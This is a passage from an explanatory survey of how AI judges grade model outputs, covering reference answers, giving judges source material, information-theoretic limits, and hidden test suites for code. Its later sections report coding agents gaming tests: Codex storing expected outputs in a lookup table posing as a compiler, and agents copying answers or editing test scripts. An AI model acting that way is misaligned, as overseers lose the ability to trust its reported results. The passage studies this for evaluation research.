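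Six models answered all 200 questions, which gave 1,200 responses. Three people graded each response and failed it if any step was wrong. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14 percent of cases in which the graders reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges under three conditions: with no reference, with an answer they had written themselves, and with the human expert's answer. In one task the judge marked a single response as correct or incorrect, and in the other it chose between a correct response and an incorrect one.

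The judges had answered the questions themselves, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong. The table shows the judges' agreement with the human graders on single responses, measured by Cohen's κ, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Its own attempt at the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
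| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

When GPT-4o judged single responses to questions it could not answer, it was barely better than chance, and the human reference raised its agreement from 0.16 to 0.81. When it chose between two responses to such questions, the reference raised agreement from 0.30 to 0.83. The margins of error are wide, at about 0.14 for single responses, but the effect is far larger. The reference helped much less on questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, as the latent-solver model would predict, since a judge that already has the right answer gains little from being told it.

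The judge's own answer is a useful control because it has the form of a reference but gives the judge no new information. On the questions GPT-4o had failed, using its own answer as the reference did not help at all, and when GPT-4o chose between two responses, its agreement fell from 0.30 to 0.16. So the benefit comes from what the reference contains rather than merely from having something to compare with.

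The table also shows a small judge with the key matching or beating a large one without it. Qwen 2.5 7B had answered 46 percent of the finance questions correctly, against 68 percent for GPT-4o. With the human reference, Qwen's agreement on single responses was 0.54 on the questions it had solved and 0.56 on those it had not. Without a reference, GPT-4o scored 0.46 on the questions it had solved and 0.16 on the others. When choosing between two responses, both judges scored 0.78 on the questions each had solved, but on the questions each had failed, Qwen scored 0.63 and GPT-4o 0.30. The comparison is rough, because the two models failed on different questions and κ depends on how many of the responses are right. But the result agrees with what Chandak and colleagues found for competition mathematics, and here the judges had to follow long written answers.

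The reference can also be a model's answer that people have checked, so a human expert does not have to write it. Krumdick and colleagues also gave the judges GPT-4o answers that people had found correct. On questions the judges had failed, agreement averaged 0.52 when they had these references, 0.57 when they had human-written ones and 0.22 when they had none. Checking a model's answer therefore seems to be nearly as good as writing one, and it should usually be cheaper.

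The human graders saw the same expert answers as the informed judges. If an expert answer was wrong, both could have repeated its error, which would count as agreement. Each answer was verified, so this is unlikely to explain much of the effect.

### Newer judges

The judges in that study date from 2024 and are weak by current standards. If answer keys mainly make up for a lack of competence, newer judges should need them less.

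*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested 14 fast decision models on JudgeBench, where the judge has to pick the correct one of two responses. These models are meant as cheap replacements for large language models that reason before giving a verdict. With a reference answer, 11 of the 14 scored between 90 and 93 percent, statistically level with Claude Opus and with GPT-5.6 when it reasoned first. One model with 4 billion parameters reached 88 percent, about 18 points ahead of Claude Haiku. It was close to Opus on everything except code, perhaps because two correct programs can look nothing alike.

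An answer key can make a cheap judge competitive with an expensive one, at least where each question has one right answer. On a test of whether responses follow precise instructions, a 4-billion-parameter judge was right 28 percent of the time with a reference answer and 50 percent with a checklist. An instruction to write three sentences without a certain word can be followed in many ways, so a good response may share no words with the reference. Reference summaries can mislead a judge for the same reason.

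Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that without a reference they tended to give credit for wrong answers. Adding the reference reversed up to 85 percent of the verdicts in some settings. Where human judgments were available, they generally agreed with the new verdicts. The leniency that Zhou and colleagues saw in mathematics therefore also occurs in other subjects, and an answer key seems to correct much of it.

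*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* reports that a reference raised a judge's balanced accuracy on short factual questions from 0.65 to 0.92. Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong answers. Part of the gain was automatic, because the right answers in the test repeated the reference. Gains tend to be smaller on tasks without checkable answers, but *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that good references also helped there, and that the smaller of the 11 judges it tested benefited more.

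### A judge that is weak in one language

A judge can also be competent at a task overall but weak in one part of it. Sutawika and colleagues wanted to train a model to solve mathematics problems in 18 languages, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A judge that is weak in Swahili may misread a Swahili solution even if it could follow the same argument in English. They gave the judge the English solution, so it only had to pick which of two solutions was closer to it in meaning, which is more like checking a translation than marking mathematics.

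The judge's accuracy rose by nearly ten points, but the gain was uneven. To see where it came from, the researchers separated the reasoning in each sampled solution from its final answer and recombined the parts. They counted reasoning as sound if it had originally led to the right answer. When both solutions ended in a wrong answer and only one contained sound reasoning, the blind judge picked the sound one 47 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance, while the informed judge picked it 60 percent of the time. But when both solutions ended in the right answer, the reference lowered accuracy from 81 to 77 percent. Perhaps the matching final answer made the unsound solution look closer to the reference than it was.

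The improvement on wrong answers is useful early in training. If a policy almost never reaches the right answer, rewarding only right answers gives it almost nothing to learn from. A judge that can recognise partly sound reasoning can still score the better attempts higher.

In training, the policy wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the judge compared every pair in both orders. Each solution received a reward equal to the share of comparisons it won. It also received automatic rewards for a correct final answer, the right format and the right language. Comparing all the pairs guards against circular preferences, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The English solution also made circular preferences less common.

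Adding the judge to the automatic rewards raised the policy's average accuracy on four test sets from 57.8 to 61.9 percent. The whole gain came from the two mathematics tests, where accuracy rose from 65 to 73 percent and from 45 to 57 percent. Accuracy fell slightly on reading comprehension and general knowledge.

These figures show the value of having the judge at all. To isolate the value of the English solution, Sutawika and colleagues also trained a policy with the blind judge. That policy averaged 63.5 percent, against 64.6 percent for the one trained with the informed judge, though it did slightly better on general knowledge. The informed judge was nearly ten points better at judging, but the policy trained with it was only about one point better. The most likely reason is that the judge was not the only source of reward. If the automatic check of final answers was still in place,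 both policies were already learning from an answer key, and the English solution could add only information about the reasoning. The one-point difference is also small enough to be partly luck. However, even the blind judge preferred solutions from the policy trained with the informed judge, which suggests that the improvement was real.

### When the judge does not believe the key

An answer key helps only if the judge uses it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by giving 13 judges keys that contradicted what they believed. For a question about who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, the researchers replaced the key's original answer, Shere Khan, with Bing Russell, a name taken at random from another answer. The judge then graded one response that named Shere Khan and one that named Bing Russell. The instructions defined the key's answer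 as correct, so the judge should have accepted Bing Russell.

The effect was largest on SciQ, a set of school science questions. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that followed the key.

| Judge | Original key | Swapped key | Accepted answers matching the swapped key | Rejected answers matching the original key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 85.5 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1 | 54.7 | 18.3 | 91.2 |
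| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3 | 58.3 | 92.7 | 24.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 83.9 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 91.8 |

GPT-4o fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent. It rejected 85.5 percent of the scientifically correct answers, so it was not simply ignoring the key, but it also rejected most of the answers that matched the swapped key. In effect, an answer had to agree with both the key and GPT-4o's own knowledge. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-4B usually accepted an answer that agreed with either. Both judges follow the key about half the time, but if they were used as a source of reward, GPT-4o would reward almost nothing, while the small Qwen model would reward almost any answer that matched the key or its own knowledge.

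Lee and colleagues conclude from comparisons of model sizes within families that the problem does not go away as models become more capable. On a set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen-3-4B lost 24 percentage points after the swap and the larger Qwen-3-30B lost 29, and Qwen 2.5 showed a similar pattern. This is good evidence that adding parameters does not help models that answer without reasoning first. But the broader claim about capability does not fit the rest of their results. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points on SciQ, and among the reasoning versions of Qwen 3, the larger model lost 14 points while the smaller one lost 40.

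The reason some judges follow the key better than others is less clear. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step widened its drop on SciQ from 49 to 66 points, because it used the reasoning to argue that the reference was wrong. Telling it to rely only on the reference narrowed the drop to 34 points. Writing out reasoning is therefore not enough to make a judge follow the key, and GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in too many ways for a comparison to identify the cause. Leading judges are now newer than GPT-5 and probably follow a key at least as well, but a small, fast judge chosen to save money may not.

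The random swaps also make the problem look worse than it usually is, because few real answer keys contain errors as implausible as naming an actor as Mowgli's enemy. When GPT-5 supplied plausible wrong references instead, such as glaciers in place of volcanoes in a question about Iceland, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell only to 77 percent.

Whether a judge should always follow the key is also debatable. If the key gives the value of an integral, it only saves the judge a calculation, and a judge that can do the integral may be right to reject the key. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges overrule a wrong reference and grade the response correctly. But if the key records a fact that the judge could not know, such as the result of an election held after its training, overruling it defeats the purpose of having a key. Fortunately, Lee and colleagues found that judges followed swapped references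 more faithfully on questions whose answers change quickly, presumably because they had weaker beliefs about those answers.

### When the key is wrong

Some answer keys contain mistakes. MT-Bench came with reference answers written by GPT-4. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 answers for mathematics and reasoning and found that 15 were either wrong or reached the right final answer through invalid reasoning.

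Extending the latent-solver model shows when a flawed key still helps. Suppose that the key is right with probability q and that the judge compares answers with it perfectly. The key then replaces the judge's own solution, so the AUC for free-text answers becomes (1 + q)/2. A key therefore helps only if it is right more often than the judge's own solution would be. The original MT-Bench key may not have met this condition. Of its 40 answers, 25 (62.5 percent) were fully sound, while human graders marked 75 percent of GPT-4o's answers to the same questions as correct.

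A flawed answer key can do more harm than an irrelevant one. Krumdick and colleagues edited good references to reach a wrong answer while keeping their style. The judges' average agreement with human graders was 0.46 with no reference, 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question, and 0.21 with the edited references. The judges could apparently ignore an unrelated reference, but a subtle error led them to reject correct responses.

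Even a good key becomes a problem once the policy is good enough. Suppose that a key is right 95 percent of the time, that the policy's errors are independent of the key's, and that when both are wrong they never give the same answer. If the policy is right with probability p, its answer matches the key with probability 0.95p. The remaining answers are mismatches, and in a share 0.05p of all cases the policy was right and the key was wrong. The fraction of mismatches that are the key's fault is therefore

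0.05p / (1 − 0.95p).

| Policy's true accuracy | Score against the key | Mismatches that are the key's fault |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 7% |
| 80% | 76% | 17% |
| 90% | 86% | 31% |
| 95% | 90% | 49% |
| 98% | 93% | 71% |

When the policy is right 60 percent of the time, a mismatch with the answer key almost always means that the policy made a mistake. Once the policy is right 98 percent of the time, most mismatches come from errors in the key, so most of the judge's rejections are wrong even though the key has not changed. This shift happens when the policy becomes about as accurate as the key.

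Under these assumptions, errors in the key reduce every model's score by the same 5 percent, so the better model still ranks higher, given enough questions. The ranking can go wrong when a model shares the key's errors. A policy that reproduced all the key's mistakes would score 100 percent while being right 95 percent of the time, and a policy that was always right would score 95 percent. Such imitation is plausible if one model wrote the key and the policy learned from that model or a close relative. Training against a judge that holds the key can also reward a policy for reproducing the key's mistakes.

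The same arithmetic suggests that an expert could repair a key efficiently by checking only the answers where a policy disagrees with it. On 1,000 questions, a 95 percent key contains 50 errors. A policy that is right 98 percent of the time would disagree with the key on 69 questions, including all 50 errors, so the expert could find them by checking 69 answers instead of 1,000. But the expert would miss any mistake that the policy shares, because the two answers would match.

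## Judges that see the source material

Someone asked an AI system the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The system looked up three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, and possibly as much as $500. A judge that saw only the reply found no error in three separate attempts, which is understandable, since declining to guess is right when information is missing. When the same judge also saw the passages, it caught the error.

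The example comes from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, in which Nitish Kumar and two colleagues at Hosho, a company that works on AI evaluation, varied the judge and the information it saw separately. The passages are not strictly privileged information, because the policy that wrote the reply had them too. Showing them to the judge removes a handicap without giving it an advantage over the policy, and they contain nothing the judge could leak to the policy.

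The experiments used seven public benchmarks covering question answering, summarisation, translation, instruction following and arithmetic. In each comparison, the informed judge also saw the material the output had to respect, and the prompt was otherwise the same. Most experiments used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers added two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to compare judges. Opus cost 17 times as much as Gemini for input and 10 times as much for output.

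Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable predictions, each with the result that would confirm it. They tested 81, and only 32 produced the required result, although 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the quantitative predictions derived from theory failed, so their measurements deserve more trust than their theory. They recorded the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders cannot check the dates, and their employer has a stake in the subject. They did report every failure.

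### What the source added

The house example comes from *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of nearly 18,000 answers from models that were given the relevant passages. Annotators marked all text that contradicted the passages or went beyond them. Kumar and colleagues gave three judges 250 answers with errors and 50 without, and asked them to quote any text that was wrong.

They scored the quotations by F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the characters flagged by the judge that the annotators had also marked, and recall is the share of the marked characters that the judge flagged. The formula is

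F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only if both are high. Without the passages, Gemini, Haiku and Opus scored 0.193, 0.185 and 0.217. With them, they scored 0.336, 0.379 and 0.476. The most expensive judge therefore did worse without the passages than the cheapest did with them.

The blind judges mostly flagged too much text. Opus flagged 75 percent of the marked text, but its F1 implies that only about 13 percent of what it flagged was marked. In answers with no errors, blind judges flagged 73 to 80 percent of the text, and informed judges flagged 25 to 57 percent. Capability mattered more when the judges could compare the answer with the passages. The gap between the best and worst judge was 0.03 without the passages and 0.14 with them.

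Part of the benefit of seeing the passages comes from how the annotators defined an error. Niu and colleagues counted a statement as an error if the passages did not support it, even if it might be true. An unsupported claim that a restaurant takes credit cards was one such error. A judge that has not seen the passages cannot determine which true statements they contain. Seeing them might help less if the goal were only to check whether the answer was true.

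The second comparison used LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) introduced in *MiniCheck*. It combines datasets in which people labelled whether a document supports a claim. Kumar and colleagues took 1,100 claims, half of them supported, and measured balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5. The blind judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587, and the informed ones between 0.775 and 0.795. Giving the cheapest judge the document raised accuracy by 0.22, compared with 0.01 for replacing it with the most expensive blind judge.

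Giving Gemini the document cut its false alarm rate, the share of supported claims it rejected, from 43 to 15 percent. Together with its balanced accuracy, these rates imply that the share of unsupported claims it accepted fell from about 42 to 26 percent. Newer models have not improved much on this task. In 2024, Tang and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 0.753 for GPT-4 with the document and 0.747 for a 770-million-parameter model that they had trained for the purpose, which cost about 400 times less to run. The comparison with Gemini is rough because their sample was different.

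### Why a stronger judge did not close the gap

Kumar and colleagues explain the result with the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. Let y be the answer, v the correct verdict and r the report of a judge that sees only y. Then

I(v; r) ≤ I(v; y),

where I(a; b) is the amount by which knowing b reduces uncertainty about a. However cleverly a judge processes the answer, its report cannot contain more information about the verdict than the answer does. The reply about the house is like the message about the cancelled flight: it would have read the same whether it was right or wrong.

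The inequality does not explain why some readers learn more than others from the same text. For that, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a set V of prediction methods that a reader is able to use. A method f reads y and assigns a probability f[y](v) to each possible verdict v. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any method in V can achieve:

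H_V(v | y) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[y](v).

The usable information in y is the amount by which reading it lowers this uncertainty:

I_V(y → v) = H_V(v) − H_V(v | y).

In Shannon's standard theory, an intercepted message in code is highly informative about the enemy's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decode it. But for a reader who cannot break the code, it contains almost no usable information. Decoding it therefore creates usable information, which seems to violate the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) resolves the conflict by explaining that processing makes existing information easier to use without adding any.

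A stronger judge has a larger set V, so its remaining uncertainty cannot be higher than a weaker judge's. But it cannot go below the uncertainty of a reader with unlimited computing power, and text unrelated to the verdict has no usable information for any reader. Shortcuts and facts differ in the same way. The answer to a mathematics problem makes information already in the problem usable, whereas the passages about house extensions add information that the reply did not contain. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of a shortcut, the secret seed of a good pseudorandom number generator. The generator's output looks random to any reasonably fast algorithm that lacks the seed, but anyone with the seed can reproduce it.

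Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, derives a similar limit without probabilities: a judge must give the same verdict on any two inputs it cannot tell apart. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, apply the idea to invented facts. Suppose a model summarises a 2021 study by a Dr. Yamamoto. If the judge lacks the resources to check whether the study exists, the summary will earn the same reward either way. Mason and Anand argue that adding judges does not help if they all read only the text.

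These arguments show that blind judges have a performance ceiling, but not how low it is. The text often contains clues to whether an answer is invented. Mason and Anand found that invented answers tended to be longer than true ones, and that length alone separated the two with an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. Combinations of such clues never exceeded 0.70. A judge can also use general knowledge to reject some false claims, and a more capable judge may know more. The three blind judges in Kumar and colleagues' comparison scored within 0.022 of one another, but all three were commercial models and two were from the same tier. That range is too narrow to show that no blind judge could do better.

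A comparison of 49 error categories supports the explanation better. Before scoring the results, the researchers rated each category by how much of the evidence for the error lay outside the output. Seeing the source raised the share of errors the judge found by 21 points on average where all the evidence lay outside the output, and lowered it by 10 points where all of it lay in the output. The rank correlation between the rating and the gain was 0.65. It fell to 0.58 without two sets of translations out of English, on which seeing the original made the judge worse.

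### How much of the source a judge needs

Kumar and colleagues also varied how much of the source Gemini saw, using 166 answers from the RAGTruth collection. When Gemini saw only the three sentences nearest each claim, about 11 percent of the source, it found 90.8 percent of the marked errors, compared with 92.7 percent when it saw the whole source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer.

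Nearly all the benefit of seeing the source seems to have come from a tenth of it. When the judge saw only the other nine-tenths, it still found 87 percent of the errors, but it did so by objecting to many more statements, correct ones included, and its false alarms nearly tripled. The relevant tenth helped mainly by showing the judge which statements were correct.

The same thing happened when the researchers gave the judge passages from a different question. The share of errors it found rose from 61 percent with no source to 76 percent, but false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. With the right passages, it found 92 percent of errors and raised 7.5 false alarms. An irrelevant source apparently makes a judge report more errors without making it better at telling real errors from correct text. In these tests, a small language model decided whether each error the judge reported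 matched a marked one, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the results for LLM-AggreFact.

When the judge had the right source, adding ten unrelated documents lowered the share of errors it found by only five percentage points. Asking the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 and barely reduced the number of errors it found.

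Seeing the source material helped little with summaries of long documents, apparently because the judge could not use the evidence in it. Access to the whole document raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, and selecting the most relevant parts for the judge brought no improvement.

### When a reference summary misleads

Many developers already have a reference answer for each test item, so they may want to show it to the judge instead of the source or alongside it. Kumar and colleagues tested both options on FRANK, a collection of news summaries with a human label for each sentence. The reference was a separate, human-written summary of the same article.

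| Material shown with the summary | Wrong sentences caught | Correct sentences rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

The article helped by stopping the judge from rejecting nearly everything. Precision, here the share of rejected sentences that were wrong, rose from 0.544 to 0.739. Adding the reference lowered it to 0.579, which removed 82 percent of the gain.

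A reference summary misleads because it is only one of many acceptable summaries. Suppose an article contains 20 facts worth reporting, and two writers each pick five at random. On average, they will share only 1.25 facts, so a judge that accepts only the facts in one summary will reject three-quarters of the correct facts in the other. Real writers agree more than this, but their choices still differ enough to affect results. *References Matter* (2025) found that some popular automatic scores, such as ROUGE, which counts overlapping words and phrases, rank summarisation models differently depending on which reference summaries the evaluator uses.

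This does not explain why the judge ignored support it could have found in the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relied on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one, but they did not test this. The result held in three runs, all with one judge on one set of summaries. References do help on questions with a single right answer, and good examples can help with open-ended writing.

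An incomplete record can mislead a judge in much the same way. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges to check answers that cited technical standards for the internet. Some cited a standard that a newer one had replaced, and the judges had to infer the replacement from the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. The researchers then deleted half the entries from a record of replacements and added a line from that record to what the judges saw. For 24 outdated citations, the line wrongly listed the old standard as still in force.

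| Judge | Caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete record | Caught with the record and a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

With a complete record, every judge caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations in the full test. The judges evidently trusted the record over their own reading, which helped when it was complete but made them miss citations when it was not. Changing the line to say, truthfully, that no replacement was recorded did not help them catch those citations. With the warning, three of the judges caught most of them again, but it also brought back false alarms about standards that a newer document had updated without replacing.

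The misleading reference summary led the judge to reject correct sentences, while the incomplete record led judges to accept wrong citations. The incomplete record would be more dangerous in training, because the policy would earn rewards for citing the outdated standards missing from it.

### Acting on a blind judge's advice

In many systems, a model revises its work after reading a judge's comments. Kumar and colleagues tested this on IFEval, a set of instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. Two small open models wrote 1,080 responses, which had to meet a total of 1,664 requirements. Each model then revised its own responses once, and the program checked the revised responses.

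| Advice before revising | Requirements met afterwards | Requirements met before but broken by the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Blind judge's report | 70% | 331 |
| Informed judge's report | 88% | 64 |
| Only a request to revise | 87% | 56 |
| True list of unmet requirements | 90% | 13 |

The responses met 84 percent of the requirements before revision, so the blind judge's advice did considerable harm. The models fixed almost as many unmet requirements with its advice (90) as with only a request to revise (98), but they broke more of the requirements they had already met. Of the 331 they broke after reading the blind judge's report, the judge had wrongly criticised 185, and the models broke the other 146 while changing something else. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85 to 73 percent after one round of judging and revision, and to 68 percent after three.

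The blind judge in this experiment saw only the response, but most deployed judges also see the user's request. In a further test, the judge therefore saw the request with the checkable requirements removed, as if a developer had put them in a separate system prompt. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points, while simply asking for a revision raised it by 6.

On other tasks, a blind judge's advice was not clearly worse than a bare request to revise. In a question-answering test where the judge saw the question but not the supporting text, accuracy fell from 77 to 73 percent after the judge's advice and to 74 percent after a bare request. On grade-school arithmetic, accuracy fell from 88 to 85 percent after the blind judge's advice, a drop that chance could explain, and to 69 percent after a bare request. A model can reread an instruction to see what it missed, but it has nothing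 new to consult about a finished calculation, and the request may have led it to doubt correct work.

Seeing the source material did not guarantee good advice. The informed Gemini judge lowered arithmetic accuracy slightly, to 86 percent, and only about a fifth of its complaints were correct. Seeing the problem does not help a judge that gets the arithmetic wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as the informed judge instead, raised results by 7 points on instruction following, 16 on question answering and 6 on arithmetic, but it lowered all three as a blind judge.

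## Hidden test suites for code

A grader with a test suite doesn't need the kind of reasoning that Gemini often got wrong when judging arithmetic. Each test consists of an input and the output that a correct program should give. The grader runs the submitted program on the input, compares the two outputs and records a pass or a fail. Given the input 3, 1, 2 and the expected output 1, 2, 3, it can test a sorting program without any ability to sort.

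Jason Wei described how writing the tests in advance saves work in checking a program. The saving grows with the program's size. A reviewer reading 500 lines an hour would need five and a half working weeks to read a 110,000-line operating system kernel. Running a few dozen tests on it takes far less time and no expertise.

Developers hide some of their tests because a program can pass a visible test by storing the expected output. Hidden tests are most informative if they are a random sample of the inputs that users will supply. A program that fails on 5 percent of such inputs has a chance of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent, of passing 100 tests, while one that fails on 1 percent has a 37 percent chance. A suite of that size therefore exposes frequent faults but misses many rare ones. Real suites are not random samples, because programmers test the cases that occur to them and may overlook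 a whole class of inputs.

### Programs that pass visible tests and fail hidden ones

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when coding agents work towards visible tests. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines in the reference version to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each task, an agent receives a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, which it can run while it revises the program. Each visible test covers a single feature. The researchers then run an average of 93 hidden tests, which combine the same features. They made about 2,000 runs with OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent that can use various models.

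One task is to build a database that accepts SQL queries. The visible tests check separately that the program can select rows, join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test may combine these operations in one query, for example by joining tables of employees and departments, grouping by a column from the joined table and filtering the result. Agents often wrote separate code for each operation, and the grouping code then could not find columns that came from the join. One such program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. The hidden suite has just 11 tests, so each is worth nine points, but an inspection of the code confirmed the fault.

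Nearly all the agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the visible and hidden pass rates the "reward hacking gap". Its 90th percentile, the value that one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

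A likely reason for the growth is that features can interact in more ways as a program gets larger. Ten features form 45 pairs, and 20 form 190. But the visible suites stay about the same size, averaging 54 tests for the largest SpecBench tasks and 53 for the smallest.

### Cheating and plain failure

The most blatant cheating in the experiment occurred on the task of writing a C compiler, a program that translates code in the language C into instructions a computer can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a table 2,900 lines long. Its submission looked up each program in the table and printed the stored output. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that scored lower on the visible tests. The search procedure chose between versions by that score, so it kept the table.

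| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table posing as a C compiler | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Real C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| SQL database with separate operations | 100% | 35% | 65 points |
| Claude's C Compiler, built against other tests | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 points |

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, because the hidden tests require nothing that the specification does not. But a test that combines several features is also harder to pass. Suppose each feature works 95 percent of the time and failures are independent. The program will pass 95 percent of single-feature tests and 0.95⁴, or 81 percent, of tests that combine four features, which is a gap of 14 points without any reward hacking.

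Several of their results suggest that the models failed at the task rather than deliberately exploiting the tests. Models that scored lower on a general-knowledge exam had larger gaps than stronger models, although their visible scores were almost the same. This would be expected if weaker models struggle to build large programs whose parts work together. When the researchers inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits and many features that did not work together or failed in unusual cases. They also say that the SQL program was not a deliberate hack.

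Claude's C Compiler, in the last row of the table, is a clearer example. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 186,000 lines under human supervision, using a well-known suite of more than 900 C programs to test it. The compiler was developed without SpecBench, so Opus 4.6 cannot have gamed SpecBench's visible tests. Almost all of the compiler's gap came from invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, but a simpler description is that the older suite didn't test for it, because it checked only that valid programs ran correctly.

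Why a program fails matters to someone trying to prevent the failure, though it may not matter to someone who just needs a working database. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible suite, the gap on the SQL task fell from 35 to 9 points, so the agents were apparently capable of the work but had lacked the feedback. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. Adding visible tests is therefore an unreliable remedy even for honest failures, and an agent that stores answers can store the new ones too.

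### Hidden tests compared with a model that reads the code

A gap cannot identify cheating by itself, so somebody may have to read the code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared hidden tests with language models that read the code. The researchers took 154 hard problems from a programming contest benchmark and put each in a folder with most of its tests and the script that ran them. They hid a random 30 percent of each problem's tests, up to ten. An agent could cheat by copying the expected answers from the visible tests into its program or by editing the script. The researchers also showed language models the problem and the finished program and asked whether the solution was legitimate.

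The tests were fair on 145 of the problems. The following table shows results for the programs that passed all the visible tests, with the published percentages for Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI converted into numbers of programs. It leaves out six correct Gemini programs because the agent deleted or edited the test script in those runs.

| Kind of program | Also passed the hidden tests | Failed a hidden test |
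|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 258 | 4 |
| Heuristic that does not solve the general problem | 3 | 3 |
| Stored answers | 0 | 2 |

The hidden tests caught both programs with stored answers but only half of the heuristics. A heuristic might solve small cases properly and return 0 for every large one, because 0 is usually right. Of the nine programs the hidden tests flagged, four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, and each of these failed only one hidden test. GPT-5 flagged one honest solution when it read the code, and the researchers know of no hack it missed. They concluded that hidden tests brought "only minimal improvement".

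The hidden tests may have added so little because Gabor and colleagues drew them at random from the same set as the visible ones. Such tests are good at exposing memorised answers. But if 0 is the right answer to most of the large cases in the set, a program that simply returns 0 for large cases will do well on both the visible and the hidden tests. SpecBench's hidden tests differ from the visible ones by design, so they can expose a program fitted to the visible kind.

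The reading models also did well partly because of the setting. Contest programs are short, and the test set contained only 12 confirmed hacks. The researchers checked every program that a detector flagged but only some of the others, so they could have missed a hack that no detector flagged. They expect the task to be harder with large programs and complicated goals, and cite a study in which models were substantially worse at spotting hacks in real software projects than in contest problems. Hidden tests also take less compute to run, and a misleading comment in the code cannot change their results.

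The tests for the nine remaining problems were unfair. Most accepted only one of several correct outputs, so an honest solution could fail. The three agents stored answers in 9 of their 27 attempts at these problems, compared with 4 of 435 attempts at those with fair tests. Three of those nine programs also passed the hidden tests. The numbers are small, but they suggest that tests that reject correct work can encourage agents to store answers, which hidden tests are supposed to catch.

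### SWE-bench Verified

The best-known hidden tests for code, those in SWE-bench, turned out to reject a good deal of correct work. SWE-bench was released in 2023 and consists of problems that users of 12 open-source Python projects had reported and developers had since fixed. A model receives the report, known as an issue, and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix, called a patch. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass on the new code, and the other checks that everything else still works.

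Some of the original tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI worked with software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems, assigning three engineers to each. They kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability. Epoch AI, a research group, described the benchmark's error rate as "relatively low".

The model was not given the tests, but the projects are public, and their code, fixes, tests and release notes are all online. A model could have seen all of these in its training data.

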